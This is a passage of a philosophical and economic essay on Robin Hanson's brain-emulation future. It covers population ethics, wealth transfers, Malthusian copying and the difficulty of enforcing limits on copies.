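Retired emulations would be in much the same position as the humans, with savings but no job, and many would run slowly to make their money last. Alexander thinks they might become the humans' political allies. Hanson expects working emulations to leave both groups alone, because they would rely on the same courts and banks and have friends among the retired. In 1994 he made a comparison with short people, asking why they don't kill all the tall people. One reason is that nobody could be sure which group would be next.

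Caplan is less reassured, because emulations would live through many generations in one human year. He calculates that if each generation had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing the humans' property, the chance of a seizure in a given year would be about 40 per cent. These figures imply roughly a hundred generations a year. Slow retirees would experience even less time in which to enjoy their savings. Hanson thinks the whole era might last only a year or two, and two years would feel like less than 18 hours at a thousandth of human speed.

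### Why humans might be poor instead

Bostrom agrees that humans who own capital could become enormously rich, but many people own none. Even in Denmark and Sweden, 30 per cent of people report that they owe more than they own. Having no wealth would hurt them much more once nobody could earn a wage. Trammell points out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that concentrated ownership causes a lot of income inequality only if capital earns a large share of all income. In rich countries, that share has historically been between 20 and 40 per cent. Bostrom expects it to approach 100 per cent if machines do all the work.

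He also thinks humans might eventually multiply until they were poor again. Some families will always want many children, and if the law keeps sharing wealth with them, everyone could end up near subsistence. *Superintelligence 18* quotes his description of humans as "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings". Anti-ageing medicine and pleasure drugs would exist, but these people probably couldn't afford them. They might be worse off than the emulations, since a poor emulation would never go hungry.

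The reading group's organiser finds this unlikely, and argues that humans would do well provided that they had some investments, nobody took too much of their property and their numbers didn't grow too fast. Families could protect themselves from other people's population growth by having few children and putting the money they saved into a trust, as Caplan suggests in Bet On It's *Good News About Subsistence*. Their descendants would be increasingly outnumbered but wouldn't have to be poor.

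But the trust would need to own the right assets. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) argues that even today nobody can buy a share of every new company, and that the fastest-growing ones often need little outside money. Bostrom adds that investors with both skill and capital may earn more than those with capital alone, and humans would be less skilled than their competitors. So human wealth could grow quickly and still fall far behind that of their competitors.

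If humans ended up at 20 points each instead of 100, the emulation world would still total 10.2 trillion points, and it would still be better than the human-only world on the total view. But the ten billion humans would be worse off than in the human-only world.

### The mere addition argument

In the 2012 discussion with Armstrong, someone asked Hanson to compare his scenario with life now. He didn't think anybody faced a choice between the two. He assumed that humans would live about as well as they otherwise would, alongside trillions of extra emulations with lives worth living, and he liked that prospect.

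This is mere addition, and Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* that accepting it can commit us to much more. With our numbers, the argument has three steps:

1. The emulation world is better than the human-only world. Every human rises from 80 to 100, and the ten trillion extra people all have lives worth living.
2. An equalised world, with the same people all at 1.1, is better than the emulation world. Total welfare rises slightly, from 11 trillion to 11.01 trillion, and nobody is worse off than anyone else.
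3. The equalised world is therefore better than the human-only world.

The third step is the Repugnant Conclusion. Most theories that avoid it refuse one of the first two steps.

| View | Is the emulation world better than the human-only world? | Is the equalised world better than the emulation world? |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Yes | Yes |
| Average | No | Yes |
| Critical-level, with c = 5 | No | Yes |
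| Critical-range, from 0 to 10 | Neither better nor worse | Yes |
| Parfit's appeal to the best things in life | Yes | No |
| Sider's formula | Yes | No |

Someone who wants to approve of Hanson's world without accepting the Repugnant Conclusion therefore has to reject making the humans and emulations equally well off. Parfit's reason is that the humans would lose the best things in life, and a gain of a tenth of a point for each emulation can't make up for that. Sider's formula gives the same answer because it favours the best off.

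People who think we have duties only to those who exist should welcome the emulation world before any emulations exist, since every human gains 20 points. Once the emulations exist, however, their interests count too. These people would then have a reason to equalise, because bringing one human down from 100 to 1.1 loses 98.9 points, while raising a thousand emulations from 1 to 1.1 gains 100. Equalising would leave the humans far worse off than if they had never made an emulation. Shulman and Bostrom describe a related argument by the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who thinks humans have reason not to create beings with such strong claims on them.

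### Where the humans' money comes from

In Parfit's version, the extra people live apart from the original ones and neither group affects the other. Nobody caused the inequality between them, so it is hard to call it unjust. In Hanson's world, however, humans can afford to retire because emulations work. If an emulated lawyer earns $12,000 and $1,000 of that goes to her lender as profit, she works one hour of every 12-hour day to pay it.

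That would be exploitation if the lenders were taking unfair advantage of her, which they could do even if she gains from the deal. A boat owner who charges a drowning man his life savings still leaves him better off than if there had been no boat. The lawyer is a little like the drowning man, since she loses her hardware if she stops paying. But competition among lenders keeps the interest down, and her wage is low because other emulations would do her job for the same money.

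A more troubling question is why humans own the capital. Suppose Ruth saved $1 million as a human lawyer, and a scan that leaves her unharmed produces a million copies of her. The human Ruth keeps the savings and retires. Her copies remember earning the same money, but they have to borrow from people like her to pay for their hardware.

Shulman and Bostrom discuss the principle that two beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status, however they came into existence. If that is right, the copies' claims don't matter less just because the copies began in a computer. Ruth could reply that she decided to make copies on these terms, but the copies remember making the same decision. Sharing the savings equally wouldn't help them much, though, because each would get about a dollar.

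The mere addition argument also leaves out a third option, which is to create the same emulations and treat them better. The lawyer's working hours each score −1.6 and her free hours each score 5, so her day is worth 0.8. If her lenders charged no interest and she spent the hour of work this saved her at leisure, her day would be worth 7.4, more than nine times as much. The emulation world could be better than a world without emulations and still be unfair, just as a factory can be good for a poor town even if its owner pays too little.

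### Equality and priority

Egalitarians think it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. The human-only world has no inequality, but it is hard to say how unequal the emulation world is. A common measure, the Gini coefficient, runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. For welfare in the emulation world it is only about 0.09, because 99.9 per cent of the population have the same level of welfare. In *Em Redistribution*, Hanson similarly says that pay would vary less than ours does, because most wages would be close to subsistence.

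We could instead measure how far each person falls short of the best off. Every emulation is 99 points below the humans, which makes a total shortfall of 990 trillion points. If a point of shortfall counted a little over one per cent as much as a point of welfare, the inequality would cancel the emulation world's whole advantage on the total view.

The usual objection to egalitarianism is that it seems to favour harming people for nothing. We could make everyone in the emulation world equal by reducing every human from 100 to 1, but no emulation would gain. An egalitarian can answer that this would be better in one way and worse overall. Prioritarians avoid the problem by caring about how badly off people are, rather than how they compare with others. On their view, a benefit counts for more the worse off the person who receives it. For welfare above neutral, one simple version takes the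 square root of each person's welfare:

V = √w₁ + √w₂ + … + √wₙ

Raising a human from 99 to 100 adds 0.05 to this sum, and raising an emulation from 1 to 2 adds 0.41, about eight times as much. So prioritarians have a strong reason to move wealth from humans to emulations.

Prioritarians may have an even stronger reason to create the emulations. By this formula, the human-only world is worth about 0.09 trillion and the emulation world 10.1 trillion. That makes the emulation world more than 110 times as good, compared with less than 14 times on the total view. The ratio is larger because giving priority to the worse off makes the first points of welfare in any life count most, and ten trillion people in the emulation world have only those first points. A prioritarian could avoid this result by adding a critical level.

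### What one human's holiday would buy

Alexander imagines a human spending as much on a cheeseburger as would keep thousands of emulations in luxury for their entire lives. Even if an emulation cost only $1 a year, a thousand lives of a century each would cost $100,000, far more than a cheeseburger. But the price of a $10 cheeseburger would still support one emulation for ten years.

Suppose a human spends $10,000 on a two-week holiday, and each of their 16 waking hours a day is two points better than it would have been at home. The holiday adds 448 points. The same money would cover an emulated lawyer's running costs for ten months. If she took that time off, each of her 12 daily working hours would rise from −1.6 points to 5, and she would gain about 24,000 points, more than 50 times as much. If emulations cost $1 a year to run, the money would give 10,000 of them a year off and add 289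 million points.

Shulman and Bostrom give a similar example, in which the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. They think this would be a strong reason to favour the digital minds when resources are scarce. Emulations might also be able to vote for transfers from humans to themselves. In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, Christiano says machine minds have a good chance of winning significant political representation in at least some countries, since they could be as persuasive and seem as sympathetic as humans.

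### Why a transfer might only create more workers

In the holiday example, the number of emulations stays the same. Suppose instead that anyone can still make copies, and the lenders give up their interest for every lawyer, present and future. A lawyer now costs $11,000 a year to run instead of $12,000. At the old wage, each copy would have $1,000 left over, so people make more copies until the wage falls to $11,000. The clients' $100 million then supports 9,091 lawyers instead of 8,333, but all of them still work 12 hours a day, so the gift hasn't given the existing lawyers any more free time. Malthus made much the same complaint about England's poor laws. On the total view, the gift has still done some good if the extra lawyers have lives worth living.

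A basic income would have the same problem. Suppose a government has $100 trillion a year to share out. Ten billion humans would get $10,000 each. If ten trillion emulations had an equal claim, everyone would get just under $10. A human can't live on that, but an emulation that costs $1 a year to run would have almost $9 to spare, so making another one would be profitable. Copying would still be profitable when the population reached 100 trillion and the payment fell to $1, because a copy could also earn a wage. The population would stop growing only when the payment and the wage together just covered the cost of running an emulation. Shulman and Bostrom therefore call the claims of such a population "effectively insatiable".

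Sharing wealth with emulations becomes a problem if every new copy is paid. *Superintelligence 17*, an earlier post from the same reading group, summarises Bostrom's view that a population will grow to its limits if new minds draw on a common pool, but need not if their makers have to provide for them. A commenter there points out that many people want to give capital to those who have none and also find the Repugnant Conclusion bad, yet repeatedly taking wealth from groups that limit their numbers helps to bring that conclusion about.

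A government could pay only the emulations that already exist. Emulated lawyers who received the money could then retire, but new copies would take their jobs at the old wage. To improve workers' lives in general, the government would also have to limit copying.

In 1994 Hanson proposed that politicians give the proceeds of a tax on uploads to people who would otherwise lose out. He conceded in a footnote that, if you count each copy separately, this would be "a tax on the poor, paid to the relatively rich".

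The footnote is right about who would hand over the money, but at subsistence the tax would mostly change how many emulations there were. Suppose each lawyer has to pay $3,000 a year. She can't live on less than $12,000, so the wage has to rise to $15,000, and the clients' $100 million supports only 6,667 lawyers. Those lawyers each keep $12,000, as they did before the tax, but 1,667 others lose their hardware. The clients get fewer contracts for their money, and the government collects about $20 million for the humans.

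In *Em Redistribution*, written about two decades later, Hanson expected a shared welfare system to move money from humans to emulations, because typical emulations would have less money than the poorest humans. He thought the system might take into account that emulations need less to live on. But it might then press poor humans to become emulations, who would be cheaper to support.

He also noticed that the comparison changes if we count whole families rather than individuals. Most humans might pay for a few emulations and leave them well provided for, while Ruth might have a billion copies, each at subsistence. A tax based on individual income would take from the few comfortable descendants of less successful people and give to the huge clan of a more successful one. If we care about welfare, though, the size of the clan doesn't help a copy who has to live on her own income.

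Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise that could satisfy nearly everyone, in which humans get 0.01 per cent of all resources and digital minds get the rest. On the total view, this is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the digital minds everything. Humans might find it more than 90 per cent as good as keeping everything themselves, provided the economy had grown enough. Paying ten billion humans $100,000 a year each would cost $1,000 trillion a year. For that to be 0.01 per cent of output, the economy would have to be about 100,000 times its present size. If the economy doubled every month, as Hanson expects, it would reach that size in less than a year and a half. At 6 per cent growth a year, roughly twice today's rate and more than Caplan thinks likely, it would take about two centuries.

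## Would fewer, better-off emulations be better?

People who argue about whether an emulation world would be good often compare it with different alternatives. Someone who expects humanity to die out soon may compare it with an empty planet, while someone who expects humans to flourish on their own will compare it with that future. Another possible alternative is a managed world, which has emulations but limits how many copies they make.

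Suppose a managed world has one trillion emulations instead of ten trillion, and each has a welfare of 50 instead of 1. There are still ten billion humans, each with a welfare of 100.

| View | Nobody exists | Human-only world | Free copying | Managed copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0 | 0.8 trillion | 11 trillion | 51 trillion |
| Critical-level, with c = 5 | 0 | 0.75 trillion | −39 trillion | 46 trillion |
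| Average | No average | 80 | 1.1 | 50.5 |

On the total view, free copying looks much better than the human-only world but much worse than the managed one. Someone who accepts a critical level can reject Hanson's world and still welcome emulations. On the average view, the human-only world still ranks first.

Philosophers disagree even about whether extinction would be worse than survival. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, quotes Parfit's belief that our descendants "might" make the future very good, and adds that "might" falls far short of "will". He also quotes the philosopher David Benatar, who thinks it would be better if there were no more conscious life at all, so on Benatar's view even the managed world would be worse than nothing.

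### Hanson's ratings

In *Choices*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson asks whether we would want his world to replace ours and what small changes might improve it. He says the answer depends on our criteria. He cites a study in which people judged possible futures for 2050 mainly by how honest, warm and friendly the inhabitants would be, and cared little about population, pleasure or poverty. By that standard, a clan of overworked emulations might rate fairly well if its members were agreeable.

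Caplan wanted a more definite answer. On Econlib (2016), he asked Hanson to rate three things from 0 for hell to 10 for paradise: the Earth as it is, the age of emulations, and the age of emulations if humans died out within a year. Hanson took him to be asking about the value of the whole future, so he changed the first item to a future in which AI never appears. Econlib (2016) gives his ratings:

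| Future | Rating |
|---|---|
| Humans continue without any AI until they naturally go extinct | 2 |
| Civilisation reaches the emulation era and has a decent chance of continuing | 5 |
| The same, but biological humans die out a year later | 4.9 |

Reaching the emulation era therefore adds three points, and losing every biological human takes away a thirtieth of that gain. Caplan wrote that this was what he had "expected and feared". He isn't worried that robots will wipe out mankind, but he thinks it would be the worst thing that ever happened. Even an infinite population of emulations, in his view, would not make up for it. He is sure Hanson would be horrified to watch it happen, and can't see how Hanson reconciles that with his cheerful view from a distance.

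Hanson replied in the comments that a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 is a "HUGE harm" if the future as a whole is hugely valuable. He also accused Caplan of believing that only creatures made of the right atoms can matter. His first reply is arithmetically sound, since the humans in our example have one trillion of the 11 trillion points, and losing that many would be a vast harm. But on the total view, another trillion emulations with one point each would fully replace the humans, which Caplan can't accept.

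The ratings are weaker evidence about a Malthusian population than they seem. Hanson's 5 includes the chance that civilisation continues, so it is higher than 2 partly because of what might follow the emulations. *Superintelligence 18* quotes him arguing that the emulations' era would be much better able to prevent the extinction of Earth's civilisation. A managed emulation world might have the same advantage, but Caplan didn't ask him to rate one.

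### The best population on the total view

Each new emulation adds a life, but it also leaves a little less for everyone else. To find the point at which the loss outweighs the gain, we need to know how welfare depends on income. A simple assumption is

welfare = ln(y / n)

where ln is the natural logarithm, y is income per head and n is the income at which life is neutral. Someone with an income of n scores 0, and someone with less has a negative score. Doubling a person's income always adds about 0.69 points, so an extra dollar helps a poor person more than a rich one. These points are not on the 100-point scale used above.

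We also assume the emulations share income equally. If a few took most of it, average welfare would be lower than the formula gives for the average income.

Suppose first that total income is fixed at Y, so that newcomers only divide it further. There are Y / y people, and total welfare is

(Y / y) × ln(y / n)

If a population of 1,000 grows by ten, everyone's income falls by about 1 per cent and each person loses about 0.01 points. The existing people lose ten points between them, or one point for each newcomer, so adding someone raises the total only if the newcomer's life is worth more than one point. A life is worth one point when income is e times n, or about 2.72n, so that is the best income on the total view.

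Newcomers usually work, though, so output grows with population. Suppose it grows as population to the power a, where a is between 0 and 1. If a is 0.9, doubling the number of workers multiplies output by 1.87 and lowers income per head by only 7 per cent. Each newcomer now costs the others 1 − a points, or a tenth of a point, so it is worth adding people until

best income = n × e^(1−a)

which is about 1.1n. The more a newcomer produces, the closer to neutral the best life on the total view becomes.

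With a critical level c, a newcomer's life must be worth enough to cover c as well as the cost to everyone else:

best income = n × e^(c+1−a)

A critical level of 0.5 is the welfare of someone with 1.65 times the neutral income. It raises the best income from 2.72n to 4.48n when total income is fixed, and from 1.1n to 1.82n when a is 0.9. On the average view, the smallest possible population is best, because in this model people are always richer when there are fewer of them.

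### When free copying goes too far

Free copying pushes income down to subsistence, whatever the best income is. If subsistence is below the best income, copying continues past the best population. If subsistence is above it, the total view would favour still more people, but they couldn't survive, so free copying reaches the best possible population.

The three lawyers each need $12,000 a year to survive. Ruth enjoys life at that income, so we can set her neutral income at $6,000, even though she couldn't survive on it.

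| Lawyer | Neutral income | Best income if total income is fixed | Best income if a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | $6,000 | $16,300 | $6,600 |
| Tom | $12,000 | $32,600 | $13,300 |
| Anna | $20,000 | $54,400 | $22,100 |

Free copying gives the best result only in Ruth's case, and only when a is 0.9. Suppose clients spend $100 million a year on contracts, whatever the number of lawyers. Free copying then produces 8,333 lawyers. If they are all like Tom, their lives are neutral and their total welfare is zero, whereas 3,066 of them earning $32,600 each would have a total of 3,066 points. If they are all like Anna, free copying gives a total of −4,257 points, whereas 1,839 lawyers earning $54,400 each would have 1,839. If they are all like Ruth, free copying still produces too many lawyers, but the total is only about 6 per cent below the best possible.

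Someone can accept the total view, and even the Repugnant Conclusion, without endorsing Malthusian growth. That growth stops when another copy would no longer earn enough to pay for its hardware, which need not be the point at which another life would no longer add to total welfare.

The result doesn't depend on using a logarithm. If lawyers are like Ruth, who scores 2 for each working hour and 5 for each free one, a lawyer who works six hours has a day worth 62 points on the earlier scale, while two who work 12 hours each have 88 between them. If each working hour scores −1.6 instead, the single lawyer has 40.4 points and the pair have 1.6. When lives at subsistence are barely worth living, a little more comfort can easily be worth more than another life.

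But the best income on the total view could still be low by our standards. Econlib (2009) quotes Hanson's estimate that median world income was then about five times subsistence. If neutral income equals subsistence, this is well above 2.72 times neutral income, so on the total view, a larger and poorer population than today's would be better even if the added people produced nothing.

Higher incomes could also require a much smaller population. When total income is fixed, doubling everyone's income halves the number of people. When a is 0.9, doubling everyone's income leaves only one person in a thousand, because each worker produces most of what they use. Anyone who wants emulations to be comfortable therefore needs to know how scarce the other resources are. A newcomer may reduce the others' incomes very little while factories can still build more hardware, but the reduction grows once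 land and energy run short.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, gives a different reason for preferring fewer people in *For The People Who Are Still Alive*. If the universe is so large that every possible person exists somewhere, declining to create someone here doesn't keep them from existing, so we should care more about giving people good lives than about creating more people. He admits he is confused about the reasoning, and a commenter asks how anything we do could matter if every possible life happens anyway.

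His discussion of variety is more useful for judging copies. He values new people partly for their differences, so the more people there are, the more he cares about how well they live. In a comment that is apparently his, he asks Hanson to choose between a thousand versions of himself, each seeing a speck of dust in a slightly different place, and a thousand times as much money. Another commenter suspects a bias towards the familiar, since people are horrified by a world with 1 per cent of today's population but see little gain in one with 100 times as many. Someone replies that the bias could work the other way, since we may think we need billions of people only because we are used to them.

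### Limiting copies without impoverishing them

Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a biochemical reactor. They expect societies would soon restrict this, since otherwise a few prolific parents could bankrupt any welfare system. They argue that if we would accept such limits for ourselves, we may also impose them on digital minds that can copy themselves. They suggest that a government could issue a fixed number of permits, or that parents could post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs. Someone who made copies might also have to share their vote with them, so that nobody could win an election by copying themselves.

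Bostrom and Shulman add that the firms and states that make digital minds may lack a parent's ordinary sympathy for a child.

A permit system would help the lawyers only if they owned the permits. Suppose the government allows 3,066 copies of Tom, and the wage rises to $32,600. If employers own the permits, they can hire whichever copy will work for $12,000 and keep the other $20,600. There would be fewer lawyers, all still at subsistence. To make them better off, the law would have to give each emulation its own permit for life and forbid anyone to rent or buy it.

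A tax on copies has the same weakness. A tax of $20,600 a year on each lawyer would also stop copying at 3,066, but the welfare of Tom's copies would still be zero.

A required endowment avoids this by making whoever creates a copy pay for its comfort. At 5 per cent interest, an endowment of $412,000 would give a copy of Tom an extra $20,600 a year, even if wages fell to subsistence. Hanson allowed in 1994 that originals might give their copies some starting wealth, but competition favours copies that start in debt because they are cheaper to make. A legal minimum would remove that advantage.

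A participant in *Superintelligence 18* suggests making each family responsible for supporting its own copies. Another replies that market economies usually work this way already. Copies living at subsistence support themselves, so the required endowment has to cover more than survival.

Short-term copies would be hard to fit into such a scheme. If each one received a permanent endowment of $412,000 for an hour's work, hardly anyone would make them. If the money went back to the original when the copy ended, the endowment would cost only the hour's interest, about $2.35, and the original could reuse it for the next copy. Originals would then have a financial reason to end their copies quickly. An original could also choose copies that had promised to hand the endowment back, so the law would have to refuse to enforce such promises.

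A population limit of any kind causes a moral loss if the lives it prevents would be good. In the same discussion, the commenter whom others address as Robin says that universal abundance requires strong limits on population growth. He describes the result as abundance for those who already exist and "the worse poverty possible for the not-yet-existing". Someone who thinks that people who never exist lose nothing will reject the comparison. On the total view the loss is real, but once the population exceeds its best size, each additional life reduces the welfare of others by more than it adds.

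### Changing what competition rewards

A government might change which emulations are profitable to copy without limiting their number. In the earlier example, employers copy Anna, who dreads the work but drafts 16 contracts a day to Ruth's 14. At a price per contract that just covered Ruth's $12,000 in costs, Anna would earn about $13,700. If the government charged $1,800 a year for each lawyer who dreaded the work, Anna's copies would no longer earn enough to pay for their hardware, and competing employers would fill the profession with copies of Ruth.

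The number of lawyers would stay the same, and all would still live at subsistence, but each would have a day worth 44 points instead of −4. Clients would pay about 14 per cent more for each contract. Such a charge would do far more good than a small cut in numbers, provided inspectors could tell the two kinds of lawyer apart.

A limit on the number of emulations, like a minimum wage for them, would have to apply everywhere. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom defines a singleton as a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A world government is only one kind, and he thinks it is a mistake to assume that every singleton would be rigid and inefficient like a large bureaucracy. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as a race in which every employer would prefer happy workers but none can afford to hire them first.

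In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes what may happen without such coordination: an "evolutionary" future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His example is the spread of farming, which nobody chose for humanity as a whole. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, but the same land could feed more of them, so they usually won when the two groups fought over territory.

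Assadi thinks that only three things could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong agreements between many governments, or a strong advantage for defence over attack. On this view, if there is a 70 per cent chance that there will be no world government, a 60 per cent chance that agreements will then fail, and a 50 per cent chance that defence will then be too weak, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 21 per cent, leaving aside extinction.

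A region with strong defences could limit copying even if its neighbours did not. Assadi compares such a region to the foragers of the Andaman Islands, who kept their way of life partly because farmers couldn't reach them. But strong defences would also stop outsiders from intervening in a region that filled its computers with miserable copies.

### Enforcement and the risk of tyranny

Hanson thought in 1994 that a ban on emulations would only delay them, because without a world government or strong international agreements some country would eventually allow them. Even with a world government, people might use cryptography to hide their copies. He argued that delay would make matters worse, because computers would keep getting cheaper. The first few dozen emulations could then fill nearly every job before anyone else had a chance, and the more sudden change would carry a greater risk of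 conflict. He also warned that especially heavy taxes on emulations might provoke a revolt.

His argument about delay applies to banning emulation, not to limiting copies once emulations exist. Limits might even help latecomers find work. His doubts about secret copying are harder to answer. As with John Smith's hidden copies, the temptation grows with the standard of living the law protects. If lawyers like Tom legally earn $32,600 and cost $12,000 to run, someone who hides 10,000 of them can gain $206 million a year. If a is 0.9 and the law is set to produce the total view's best income of $13,300, the gain is under $13 million. Adding a critical level of 0.5 raises it to about $99 million. Limits are therefore hardest to enforce under the views that require better lives for emulations.

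Governments could make cheating less attractive by paying large deposits that they would lose if they broke an agreement, which Assadi says others have proposed for environmental treaties. They might also build what Bostrom and Shulman call treaty bots, machines that enforce an agreement between parties that don't trust each other. Each side would have to be sure that the other hadn't hidden a flaw in the machines. Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest whose entrants wrote software for inspecting nuclear warheads and deliberately hid flaws in it. The winning program could approve a fake containing only a tiny amount of nuclear material. Software for counting emulations could contain a similar hidden flaw.

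Effective enforcement would create a different danger, because an authority that could inspect every computer and decide who may be copied could also fill the world with its own supporters. "Any system becomes feasible once you assume a monopoly on power," a commenter remarks in *Superintelligence 18*. Bostrom and Shulman warn that better coordination could make despots harder to overthrow, and that treaty bots could enforce tyranny as permanently as minority rights. Bostrom accepts that singletons could be "good, bad, or neutral". Shulman similarly thinks that clans whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group could help solve global coordination problems but might also override human values.

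The danger is a good reason to prefer agreements that many governments can check and revise over a single permanent ruler, though such agreements would be easier to break. It is a weaker reason to leave copying unregulated, because free copying could also concentrate power in a few enormous clans.

Even a well-meaning authority could choose the wrong number of emulations, since it would have to estimate the neutral income, and people disagree widely about what that is. Suppose total income is fixed and the authority aims for the population that is best on the total view. If its estimate is twice the true figure, it allows too few emulations and loses about 15 per cent of the highest possible total wellbeing. If its estimate is half the true figure, it allows too many and loses about 39 per cent.

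Errors matter much more if a is 0.9. An estimate twice the true figure loses over 99 per cent of the best total. An estimate half the true figure allows about a thousand times too many emulations, all with lives worse than neutral if they can survive at all. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many permanent choices early. A government that starts with a low limit can raise it later, but one that sets it too high can correct the mistake only by pausing or ending existing emulations.
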